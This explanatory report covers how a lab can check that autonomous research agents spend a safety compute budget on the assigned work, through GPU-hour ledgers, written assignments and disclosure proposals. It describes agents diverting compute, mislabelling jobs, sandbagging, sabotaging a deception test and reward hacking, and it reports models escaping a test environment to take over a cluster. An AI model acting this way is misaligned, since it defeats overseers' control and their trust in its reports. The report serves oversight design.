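# Verifying that autonomous research agents spend their compute on the safety work assigned to them

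## What it means to use a safety compute budget as directed

An autonomous research agent is an AI model that plans, runs and reports experiments with little human direction. AI companies have begun to give these agents some of their safety research, meaning research into how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. The experiments need the same specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) that the companies use to build and run their products, and these chips are scarce. The company therefore gives the agents a safety compute budget, a stated amount of computing time set aside for safety research. Someone must later check whether the agents spent that time on the assigned work and whether they really tried.

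Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved or used for one hour, and the two counts can differ. A company that reserves 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 14 days has reserved 32 × 24 × 14 = 10,752 GPU-hours, even if no program ever runs on them. If programs keep the chips busy four-fifths of the time, the company has used about 8,600 GPU-hours. Both figures are correct, so a record is nearly useless unless it specifies whether it counts hours reserved or hours used.

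This report uses those 32 chips, an invented case, as its example from here on. Suppose the company gives them to a group of agents and asks for a training method that makes a model deceive its users less often. The agents spend the budget by launching jobs on the company's cluster, its pool of linked chips. A job is one program run, with a start, an end and a set of chips. The compute ledger is the record that assigns every GPU-hour to a job, to idle time or to "unexplained".

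### Why labs want agents to do safety work

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system built on a language model as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next steps within that stage. A person who prompts a chatbot at every step is doing the research themselves and using the chatbot as a tool.

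In July 2023, before AI agents could do much safety research, OpenAI set itself the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it could then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the effort. Good human researchers are hard to find and slow to train, but if an AI model can do their job, a company can get more research done by adding chips.

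Anthropic's second reason is that safety research has to keep pace with AI development, now that AI does a good part of the work of building the next AI. In September 2026, the company estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). All the work Anthropic measured had some human involvement.

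An experiment from spring 2026 illustrates these assignments. Anthropic asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the known problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Each copy had its own workspace, a forum shared with the others, access to a server that scored its attempts, and a deliberately vague starting direction. The score ran from 0, where the strong student does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, and The Decoder reports that the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. In a later project, Claude trained models on its own to reduce ten common failures, including deception. According to Anthropic's technical report, the best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

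OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) notes that some agents in the spring experiment found ways to raise their score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, which is known as reward hacking. This is a reason to check how agents use their compute, because a lab that looked only at the score would have counted the reward hacking as research.

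### Four claims in one sentence

"The agents used the budget as directed" sounds like a single statement. It contains four, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. The consumption claim: programs actually consumed the compute. The evidence is telemetry, meaning measurements taken from the hardware, such as power draw and memory use.
2. The assignment claim: the jobs that consumed it were the jobs the lab had assigned. This takes a log that ties each job to the agent that launched it and to the task it served.
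3. The labelling claim: those jobs were the safety work that their labels described. To establish it, someone has to look at what a job computed, through its code, its data and its outputs.
4. The effort claim: the agents worked with full effort and reported truthfully. Here the lab needs an audit of the results, and some idea of how well the agents could have done.

Each claim about how the budget was used implies the earlier ones but not the later ones. Full power draw shows that a chip is computing, but not whose program it is running. A complete job log identifies the program's owner, but not what the program does. Even if a job runs the labeled experiment to completion, the agent may have secretly chosen settings it expected to fail.

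The quality of the work product (the code, data, results and report that the agents hand in) is poor evidence of how much compute went into it. Agents that hand in an excellent training method may have used 3,000 GPU-hours on it and another 7,752 on something else. The work product is also hard to judge by itself. Ding and colleagues examined the public record of 24 working research systems and found that 83 percent came with released code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A trace is the full record of commands, file changes and outputs, and it shows what an agent actually ran, while code shows only what it could have run. A lab is better placed than the public because it can require its own agents to keep traces, but it has to do so before the work starts.

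### Five ways to fall short

Idle chips are the most mundane failure and require no bad intent. If a download stalls on the third day and no agent notices, all 32 chips might sit idle for three days, leaving 2,304 GPU-hours unused. The consumption claim would then be false, but a ledger that counts reserved hours would still show the full 10,752.

Diversion means spending budgeted compute on something other than the assigned work. Suppose one of the agents uses eight of the chips for four days, or 768 GPU-hours, to run a job for a product team that asked it for help. The assignment claim is then false because no assigned job accounts for those hours, though the consumption claim is still true, since programs did use the compute. Diversion can also start without a request from a colleague. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a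 restricted test environment in July 2026 and took over one of the company's computing clusters.

Suppose the same agent launches a job under the assigned project and labels it "deception training, run 14", but has it train the model on programming problems to raise its coding scores. This is mislabelling, and it breaks the labelling claim. Because every line in the job log looks right, a lab that catches diversion easily can miss mislabelling altogether. Mislabelling can also be innocent. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that telling safety research from capability research (work that makes models more able) is harder than detecting or counting compute, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. An agent may therefore label a job as safety work in good faith, and a reviewer may still object.

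The first three claims can all be true of an agent that sandbags or sabotages its research, but the effort claim cannot. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. For example, an agent that could find a good method might try only weak variants of it, then report that the approach does not work. Sabotage is deliberately making research reach a wrong result. An agent might remove the hardest questions from the deception test so that a bad method passes. The effort claim is also false if an agent hacks its score and presents the number as a finding, even if its only aim was to get that number.

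Honest failure breaks none of the four. The agents run every assigned job, try hard, find that the method does not work and report that. This is common in research, and a result can also hold up in the experiment but fail outside it. The Decoder reports that the gain achieved by Anthropic's nine agents did not carry over to production, which can happen without bad faith. Honest failure is on the list because it resembles sandbagging. In both cases the lab gets a full ledger, correct labels and a weak result, but treating the two alike would be a serious mistake.

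### Who is checking whom

The discussion so far has been about a lab checking its agents, which is the main subject here. But governments, funders or a public to whom the lab has made promises may also need to check the lab itself, and what the checker can see differs between the two cases.

Because a lab owns the cluster, it can install meters that its agents cannot touch, read every log and rerun any job. The scale of the work still makes checking hard, and the agents may understand the experiments better than their reviewers do. Outsiders who suspect the lab itself are looking for diversion by management, but they see only what the lab shows them, and the lab has money at stake. Gan describes customer service, capability research and safety research as three uses competing for the same chips, and quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Management can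 move any hour of compute in such a pool from safety research to a paying customer without leaving a physical trace.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its compute, including the share spent on safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* puts that share at about 6 percent of research compute for one week. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. IFP wants the US government and industry to go further and build a data center whose workings outsiders can fully verify. Any such arrangement depends on the lab's own records, so a company that cannot tell what its agents did with 10,752 GPU-hours has no reliable evidence to show an inspector.

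### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-known safety compute budget so far ended in an argument that nobody could settle. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The team aimed to build an automated researcher, so this was also an early promise of compute for the kind of work that agents now do.

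Ten months later Sutskever and Leike had both left, and OpenAI no longer had a separate Superalignment team. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". heise's *AGI* cited a TechCrunch report that the company had often turned down requests for even a fraction of the promised compute.

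The fullest account is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article that drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said the team never received anything close to 20 percent and instead got an ordinary allocation, which the company reassessed every quarter. They also said executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. Most said the trouble had worsened after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but the sources agreed about the shortage itself, and Leike's public statement is consistent with their account.

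In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute safety research was getting (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* paraphrases OpenAI's answer as saying it would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years", and mentions no current percentage. Altman added on social media that the 20 percent was for safety efforts "across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

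Kahn's reporting is strong evidence that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it promised, and the wording left nearly everything open to interpretation.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how the promised compute would be spread over the four years, which end in July 2027. The promise could have meant 20 percent in each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured, hypothetically, 10,000 chips by July 2023, it had to give safety work 2,000 chips throughout the first year on the first reading, 500 on the second, and 100 on the third, assuming 1 percent. An auditor who found 300 chips in use for alignment in May 2024 would have had to report a gross violation, a shortfall or a surplus, depending on the reading.

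The base of the percentage was also unclear. "Secured" could cover chips that a company owns, rents or perhaps has only ordered. Outsiders have to estimate even the simpler quantities, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that the compute a developer uses is not the same as the compute it owns. The words "to date" also fixed the base in July 2023. If a company's capacity doubles every year, 20 percent of the 2023 stock is only 2.5 percent of the total three years later. Both the senators' letter and Altman's post left out "to date" and referred only to 20 percent of computing resources, a far larger promise.

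In the original announcement, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected many teams to contribute, so the text gives some support to Altman's reading that the compute was meant for the whole company. The stated purpose of the compute, however, broadened over time. In 2023 OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. By August 2024 the promise covered "safety efforts" in general, so those existing efforts could count toward the 20 percent.

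Kahn's sources could therefore have been right about the team, and OpenAI right about the company. A count of GPU-hours by project would have shown whether both were right, but Kahn's article includes no such count from its sources, and neither does NDTV's account of OpenAI's reply.

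## Defining the assigned work before any compute is spent

OpenAI's pledge was hard to check because its wording was so vague. A lab that gives agents a compute budget can avoid this by writing down the assignment before the agents start. It should be specific enough that a reviewer from another team could pick any job from the log and decide whether it is part of the assignment.

The assignment document has to be written before any job runs, because almost any job can pass for safety research afterward. The agent that trained a model on programming problems under the label "deception training, run 14" could explain that it was testing whether coding practice makes a model more honest. That is a reasonable research question, and a reviewer with no earlier document to compare the job against would struggle to reject the explanation. If the assignment lists the permitted training data, and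 programming problems are not on the list, the reviewer can reject the job without guessing at the agent's motives.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies build tools to detect agents "egregiously misusing compute", for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. Such a tool needs a list of authorized runs. IFP would apply the same idea to government policy by specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Crossing a threshold would shift resources toward spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer.

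### What the assignment should fix

For the 32 chips and 14 days of the running example, the assignment might contain six items.

1. The research question: which training method most reduces the rate at which a given model deceives its users, as measured by a test that the agents cannot edit?
2. The planned experiments: test the starting models, try 20 short pilot runs, and compare the four best methods in three long runs each. Then train a larger model twice, once with the winning method and once with the company's usual one.
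3. The permitted models and data: two named models and two named collections of conversations. The agents may not use customer data or copy trained models out of the project.
4. The minimum and maximum spend: jobs may use up to 10,752 GPU-hours. If they use fewer than 7,200, the agents must explain why.
5. The deliverables: the code, the data, the scores of all 34 trained models, the traces, and a report that covers the methods that failed.
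6. A rule for changing the plan.

The agent does not have to deliver a method that works, because requiring a success would give it a reason to fake one. Some of Anthropic's agents hacked their score in the spring 2026 experiment even without such a requirement. Similarly, an agent that uses less than the minimum spend of 7,200 GPU-hours only has to explain why. If the minimum were a quota, an agent that found the answer early could meet it by running useless jobs.

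A detailed plan can also restrict agents too much. In the same experiment, the agents beat the human researchers after starting from a deliberately vague direction. The result doesn't prove that vagueness helped, but it is a good reason not to script every run. The sensible compromise is to fix the question, the test, the data and the total compute, and to let the agents choose the methods.

Much then depends on the rule for changes. Suppose the agents may swap one method for another only if they record the change and the reason before they launch the job. A person must approve any new model, any new data, any alteration to the deception test, and any change that moves more than 400 GPU-hours, which is slightly more than one long run. An agent could get around that limit by splitting a big change into several small ones, so the unapproved changes together may not exceed 1,000 GPU-hours. Waiting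 for approval can also waste compute. If all 32 chips stand idle for a day while a manager decides, the project loses 768 GPU-hours.

### Where safety work ends and capability work begins

A list of approved experiments answers most questions about the agents, but the lab also needs a boundary between safety work and capability work. Without one, it can't determine whether the approved experiments are safety research, or whether a job the agents want to add halfway through would be. Outsiders also need such a boundary to interpret the regular compute disclosures that Lifland proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026).

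Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define capabilities work for a policy that would limit how much compute companies spend on making AI more capable. They set three requirements for the definition. First, cutting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the cuts should still have this effect when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

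They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three requirements. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. Their scheme therefore exempts some work, including what they call "narrow safety activities". In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless activity as capability work than exempt a real capability activity. They also consider activities that need little compute too small to matter.

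Westover and Sheffield suggest cutting the exemption for narrow safety work if it proves too hard to judge which work qualifies. All 10,752 GPU-hours would then count against the company's limit on capability research, so a manager who chose a safety project over a capability project of the same size would gain no room under the limit.

The verdicts below apply these principles to three jobs that the agents might propose. Westover and Sheffield might rule differently.

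One job trains the model to admit when it does not know something. The trained model deceives users less often, but it also gives fewer wrong answers, and customers like it better. The company asked for this kind of method, and it also makes the product more capable. A rule that errs toward false positives would class the job as capability work.

In another job, an agent writes 50,000 conversations in which a model gains by lying, along with a program that scores the model's replies. This is safety work if the conversations are used as a test, but developers can also train models on scored conversations, and a company could describe much of its ordinary data production as test-building. A definition meant to prevent such relabeling would count the job as capability work unless the company kept the conversations out of its product training. The lab can write that condition into the assignment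 and check it later.

The hardest case to classify is also the one that uses the least compute. An agent uses 40 GPU-hours to rewrite the training code so that every run takes 20 percent less time, which saves the project more than 900 GPU-hours on the long runs alone. If other teams copy the code, they also save a fifth of their training time. Under Westover and Sheffield's principles, the job's classification hardly matters because it uses less than 0.4 percent of the budget. That is sensible for limiting the total compute that goes into capability research, but it fails here because the benefit of faster code depends almost not at all on the compute used to write it. Any boundary that weighs activities by their GPU-hours will have the same problem.

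Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, draw the line more strictly, counting compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the same work also improves safety. By that rule, all three jobs would count as capability work. But they also describe the exempt category as research with "minimal" capability externalities (side effects on capabilities), so a job with a small effect could arguably go in either group. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot use exempt compute to make large capability gains.

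To let outsiders judge that, they would have each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute each used. If the draws are independent, a project with 10 percent of the exempt compute has about a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once, and one with 1 percent has about a 26 percent chance. The method is good at exposing a large capability project that a company has filed under safety, but it would almost never expose the 40-hour rewrite.

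These rules suit an outsider who fears that a company will hide capability research. But a lab that used the strict rule to judge its own agents would record honesty training as diversion, even though the agents did what the lab told them to do. The lab should therefore ask separately whether each job was part of the assignment and whether it also made models more capable. The agents are responsible for the first, but the second is mostly the responsibility of the managers who chose the project. The lab can get some evidence on the second by giving each model standard coding and mathematics tests before and after training. A third question is whether each job did what its label described.

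### Publishing the work instead of judging its purpose

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy proposals, doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more than regulators about their own research and most of it will probably mix the two. Its August 2026 proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, would instead require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, or donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the work had been published, rather than judge its purpose.

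The argument is that a company doing capability research on this compute would bear the full cost but share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would do better to use the compute for safety.

The required share would start at about 5 percent, low enough that the public could accept the outcome even if the companies spent all of it on capabilities. By default, the companies would publish all results, and all code except for exemptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress became public. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, the required share would rise to about 25 percent.

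The AI Futures Project acknowledges a serious drawback. A company may keep its production code and algorithms out of the published experiments to prevent leaks, which "can make the safety work less relevant". In the running example, the lab might have its agents test honesty training on an older public model with public training code. Everyone could check the work, but the lab would still have to find out whether the method helps the model its customers use. That step is difficult even without such a restriction, as Anthropic found after its spring experiment.

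Publishing safety research would not prevent it from also advancing capabilities. When the AI Futures Project modeled its proposal, it assumed that 70 percent of compute would serve customers, 25 percent would go to published safety research and 5 percent to capability research. It also assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as the capability research did.

The incentive also affects companies but not agents. An agent pays nothing for the chips and has no obvious reason to care whether a competitor benefits, so the prospect of publication would not deter it from running a job of its own. Publication could still help catch that job if somebody reads the code, but a lab can read its agents' code without publishing it. The written assignment is the better tool for checking agents, but publication is more useful for checking the company because it gives outsiders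 evidence for claims they would otherwise have to take on trust.

The AI Futures Project considers another approach competitive with its own. Auditors would verify that compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability findings into its best models. The required share would depend on the size of those gains. Auditors would have to judge the purpose of the research, which publication was supposed to avoid, but they would also produce an estimate of spillover.

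### What it costs not to know the spillover

Gan offers a reason to want that estimate. In his economic model, a regulator must choose a fixed division of compute between capability research, safety research and customers before it knows how safety research works. The regulator considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive than expected, and in three it also advances capabilities. Gan measures how bad a choice is by its regret, which is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known the truth.

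In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the period of rapid AI progress, and the regulator's worst regret is 5.90 percentage points. Learning whether spillover exists would cut that regret to zero, but learning whether safety research is weakly productive would not reduce it. In the ten possibilities without spillover, the fixed choice is at most 0.15 points worse than the informed choice.

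Spillover matters so much in the model because it changes how much customers lose when compute moves into safety research. If that research also advances capabilities, the move delays better models less, and customers lose less, than the regulator assumed. The regulator could have required more safety research within the same limit, so its mistake is to require too little. The usual worry is almost the opposite, that spillover simply lets capability research get around a rule.

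These numbers come from an assumed scenario. Gan takes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed as a starting point based on risk judgments, not as an estimate. He also assumes that measuring spillover is free and always accurate, but the borderline jobs above suggest that a real classification would be neither. His result therefore supports recording spillover job by job, but it gives little guidance on how much a lab should spend on the measurement.

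### Setting an expected spend

The assignment also needs a forecast of how much compute the work should use, because 10,752 GPU-hours is only the size of the reservation. For the experiments, the lab can calculate this with simple arithmetic if it has timed similar runs before.

| Planned work | Runs | Chips per run | Hours per run | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the two starting models | 2 | 8 | 6 | 96 |
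| Short pilot runs | 20 | 8 | 6 | 960 |
| Long comparison runs | 12 | 16 | 24 | 4,608 |
| Runs on the larger model | 2 | 32 | 36 | 2,304 |
| Tests of the trained models | 34 | 8 | 4 | 1,088 |
| Reserve for failures and repeats | | | | 1,696 |
| Total | | | | 10,752 |

The planned jobs come to 9,056 GPU-hours. The minimum of 7,200 is about four-fifths of that, which allows for runs that finish early or that the agents sensibly cancel.

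The table leaves out the compute the agents themselves need to read, plan and write code. In this example, the agents run on the company's ordinary servers under a separate limit counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Their own compute use is much harder to forecast because nobody knows in advance how much thinking a research problem will take.

The time a task takes a skilled person is a rough guide to how many tokens an agent needs for it. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares this time with the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve the task. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the tokens needed rise with human time according to a power law, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore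 needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

Suppose a skilled researcher would need six weeks, or 240 working hours, to plan the deception project, write its code and analyze its results. One of AISI's cybersecurity exercises takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The deception project is 12 times as long, so the power law gives 170 million to 360 million tokens.

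AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. By this rule, six weeks of work would take several billion tokens, far more than the power law gives. The rule also rises faster with task length. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the tokens by about a thousand under the rule of thumb, but only by between 18 and 60 under the power law. A software-rebuilding test that AISI cites falls between the two estimates, with a model using up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

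A forecast that runs from 170 million to several billion tokens is too wide to show that an agent wasted half its allowance, but it can reveal a gross shortfall. If the agents report that they finished six weeks' worth of research with 2 million tokens, someone should find out how. AISI's data suit this purpose because they record the fewest tokens that any agent needed, so they are a better guide to a sensible minimum than to a maximum.

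The compute limit should be generous. Agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity problems only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A tight limit can make a capable agent fail, and the lab might then suspect it of deliberately underperforming.

Even the minimum should be treated with caution. AISI reports wide variation around the trend, calls human time an imperfect measure of difficulty, and has tested the relationship only in software and cybersecurity. Newer models also solve some tasks with fewer tokens, so a minimum based on last year's agents may be too high. Extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score stopped rising within its usual budget. In the deception project, agents can check part of their work because the test returns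 a score within hours, but they have no equally quick way to find out whether the model will be honest with real users.

After a few such projects, the lab's own records should be a better guide than AISI's trend. Whatever the source, the assignment should state the expected range before the first job starts, because a forecast written after someone has seen the actual compute use will tend to match it.

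## Accounting for every GPU-hour

The forecast of 9,056 GPU-hours is useful only if the lab can later measure what the agents actually used. The compute ledger provides that measurement, and it rests on an identity that must hold over any period:

installed capacity = assigned jobs + other jobs + idle time + unexplained remainder

Installed capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Assigned jobs are those the assignment document covers, and other jobs are those launched openly for a different purpose. Idle time is chip time during which no program ran. The remainder is the installed capacity that these three categories don't account for.

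In the running example, the capacity is 10,752 GPU-hours. Suppose the scheduler, the program that hands out chips to waiting jobs, recorded 10,200 GPU-hours of jobs, all of them on the assigned list. The planned experiments took 9,056 GPU-hours, and failures and repeats took the other 1,144. The lab enters the remaining 552 GPU-hours, or 5.1 percent of capacity, as idle, so the ledger balances.

The total would still have come to 10,752 GPU-hours if an agent had used those 552 hours for something else. The lab calculated idle time by subtraction, so it counted the hours used by any program that bypassed the scheduler as idle. An agent with direct access to one of the machines could start such a program by hand. Unless the lab measures idle time separately, the unexplained remainder will always be zero.

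### Reconciling three records

The lab can account for every GPU-hour using three records from different sources. The chip inventory lists every chip by serial number and location, and the lab can check it against purchase or rental papers and a physical count. The scheduler's records show which job held which chips, and when. Hardware readings show how much power each machine drew and whether each chip was running a program. The agents affect the scheduler's records whenever they launch a job, so the lab should send the hardware readings to storage that the agents cannot edit, as an independent check.

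A comparison of the inventory with the scheduler's list exposes chips that the company owns or rents but never put under the scheduler's control. The lab can then match the scheduler's records to the hardware readings, chip by chip and minute by minute. For the 32 chips, the result might look like this:

| GPU-hours | Chip busy | Chip not busy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler had a job on the chip | 8,600 | 1,600 | 10,200 |
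| Scheduler had no job on the chip | 200 | 352 | 552 |
| Total | 8,800 | 1,952 | 10,752 |

Only 352 of the supposedly idle hours were idle. During the other 200, or 1.9 percent of capacity, the GPUs were running a program that the scheduler had not started. A technician may have been testing the machines, a job may have kept running after the scheduler marked it as finished, or an agent may have run something of its own. The ledger should list these hours as unexplained until someone finds out what was running and moves them to the right line.

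The lab also needs to examine the 1,600 GPU-hours in which a job held a chip without using it. Short gaps are normal, since programs wait for data or for the slowest machine in a group. But a single 50-hour stall on all 32 chips would also add up to 1,600 GPU-hours, so the lab has to check when the gaps occurred as well as their total.

Total electricity use is too coarse a measure for this work. Epoch AI puts the power draw of a server at 1,275 watts per H100. If the draw falls to a third of that when the chip is idle, which is an assumption for this example, the 32 chips would use about 12,050 kilowatt-hours over the 14 days. The 200 unexplained hours account for only 170 of those, or 1.4 percent, and ordinary variation between programs could easily hide a difference of that size. Frequent readings from each chip would reveal it. One reading every ten seconds comes to about 3.9 million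 readings for the whole project, which can be stored on a laptop.

Even a perfect reconciliation supports only the claim that programs consumed the compute. It reveals work run outside the scheduler, but not what the scheduled programs were for.

### Reserved, busy and productive hours

Three figures for the project's compute use are defensible in this example: 10,752 GPU-hours reserved, 10,200 allocated to jobs, and 8,800 busy. Known jobs account for 8,600 of the busy hours. The reserved figure is the right one for a company that promised to set chips aside, because nobody else could use them during those 14 days. The busy hours in known jobs are a better guide to what the agents did with the chips.

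Busy GPU-hours can still be wasted. Nvidia's standard utilization figure measures the share of time that at least one program was running on the chip. A small, badly written program can push this figure close to 100 percent while using a fraction of the chip's computing capacity. Crashes waste compute too. If a comparison run on 16 chips fails after 20 hours and nobody saved a copy of the partly trained model, 320 busy GPU-hours are lost.

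The lab should include all failed runs in the total and list crashed runs separately. If it reported only productive hours, someone would have to decide which failures were useful. A run that shows a method does not work counts as productive research, but a crash caused by a typing error usually doesn't. Listing crashes separately will also reveal any agent that crashes far more often than other agents, whether through carelessness or intent.

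### Converting one chip into another

So far every chip in the example has been an H100. Large companies use many kinds of chips, and in a total of GPU-hours, an hour on the weakest chip counts the same as an hour on the strongest. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each chip can perform per second, according to its specification. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100, while Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

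The choice of chip could change the safety budget by a factor of almost four. The 10,752 GPU-hours the company promised would give the agents about 7,060 H100-equivalent hours on Trainium2 chips, or about 27,200 on GB200 chips. A promise of compute should therefore name the chip or be stated in H100-equivalent hours.

The conversion is only approximate because it relies on one number from the chip's specification. Many experiments depend more on how much memory a chip has, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, or whether the researchers' code runs on it. Gan points to a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the company could have leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly. A company could give its safety agents the chips that no other team wants and still report a large number of H100-equivalents. The ledger should list the original chip types next to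 the converted total so that readers can notice this.

With a common unit, outsiders can attempt a rough reconciliation themselves. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the power capacity the company had disclosed and from its reported spending on rented computing. For the end of 2025, the disclosed 1.9 gigawatts implied 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and spending implied 1.64 million, about 6 percent less. For the end of 2024, however, spending implied 506,000, almost a third more than the 384,000 implied by power. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both years, so neither comparison is evidence of misreporting.

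Anthropic's figures for 2025 are less consistent. Its reported spending on cloud computing was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, but a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors put Anthropic's year-end power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several innocent explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, but an insider with the inventory and invoices could probably find out in an afternoon.

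### What belongs in the total

A ledger can balance and still leave out compute it should include. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed seven principles for deciding what to count. They were addressing a different problem, that of laws that apply to an AI model once its development passes a certain cost or amount of compute. Such laws give developers a reason to report too little. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its model V3 but left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

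A company that has promised compute to safety research has the opposite incentive, because it gains by overreporting. The principles are still a good test of the ledger, but some of them need to be reversed.

The first principle is to count everything the developer spends on a project, including failed attempts and discarded versions. The ledger in the example does this for jobs on the 32 chips, but it omits the compute for the agents' own thinking, which the lab counts separately in tokens. The first principle covers that compute too, so it belongs in the ledger on its own line. The lab may have to estimate it from the token count, and the fourth principle allows reasonable estimates where exact figures are hard to get.

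Casper and colleagues would leave out the compute behind models and data that others have released for free. They would still count material that the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began, because a developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model to avoid counting its compute. For a safety budget, the danger is that the company includes compute it would have spent anyway. The agents in the example start from two existing models. If the company counted even part of the compute used to train those models, it could report a huge safety budget without running any extra experiments.

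The third principle would exempt work that only reduces risks to society and has no side effect on capabilities. Applied literally, it would remove from the total the hours that a safety ledger is meant to count. But the exemption also has a useful requirement, which is that the developer justify it in writing so that an auditor can check it. A lab can ask for the same justification for each job it counts as safety research.

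The next principle is to itemize the report and explain every estimate and exemption, so that a company can't hide a doubtful item inside a large total. Another is to update it regularly because chips and methods change, although a lab should not change its conversion rates halfway through a budget. The last is to set separate limits for cost and compute, since each can expose errors in the other. For example, if the agents send questions to another company's model, the lab can't see how many chips were used to answer them, but it does receive a bill.

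The ledger therefore fails the test in one place, the agents' own thinking, and the lab can fix that with one more line.

### From one project to a whole company

The ledger identity also applies to a company with a million chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. Lifland proposed in November 2026 that AI companies make regular "verified compute allocation disclosures", and Dean and Larsen proposed the same a week later.

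Lifland describes two jobs an auditor would have. The first is to confirm that the compute the auditor can see went to the uses the company claims, which checks how the company divides its capacity between the lines of the identity. The second is to confirm that the company has no compute the auditor can't see, which checks whether it has reported all of its capacity.

Under the steps Dean and Larsen set out, the company logs every workload, with details such as its owner and the data it used. It converts the GPU-hours to a common unit and sorts the workloads into categories using a mixture of AI and human judgment. It then estimates idle compute, which includes spare machines kept ready for breakdowns, machines under repair, and new racks not yet in use. Every two weeks or so it publishes the resulting shares of compute, along with its conversion rates, its methods, an estimated error rate,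 and any discrepancy that a third-party auditor could not resolve when checking the result.

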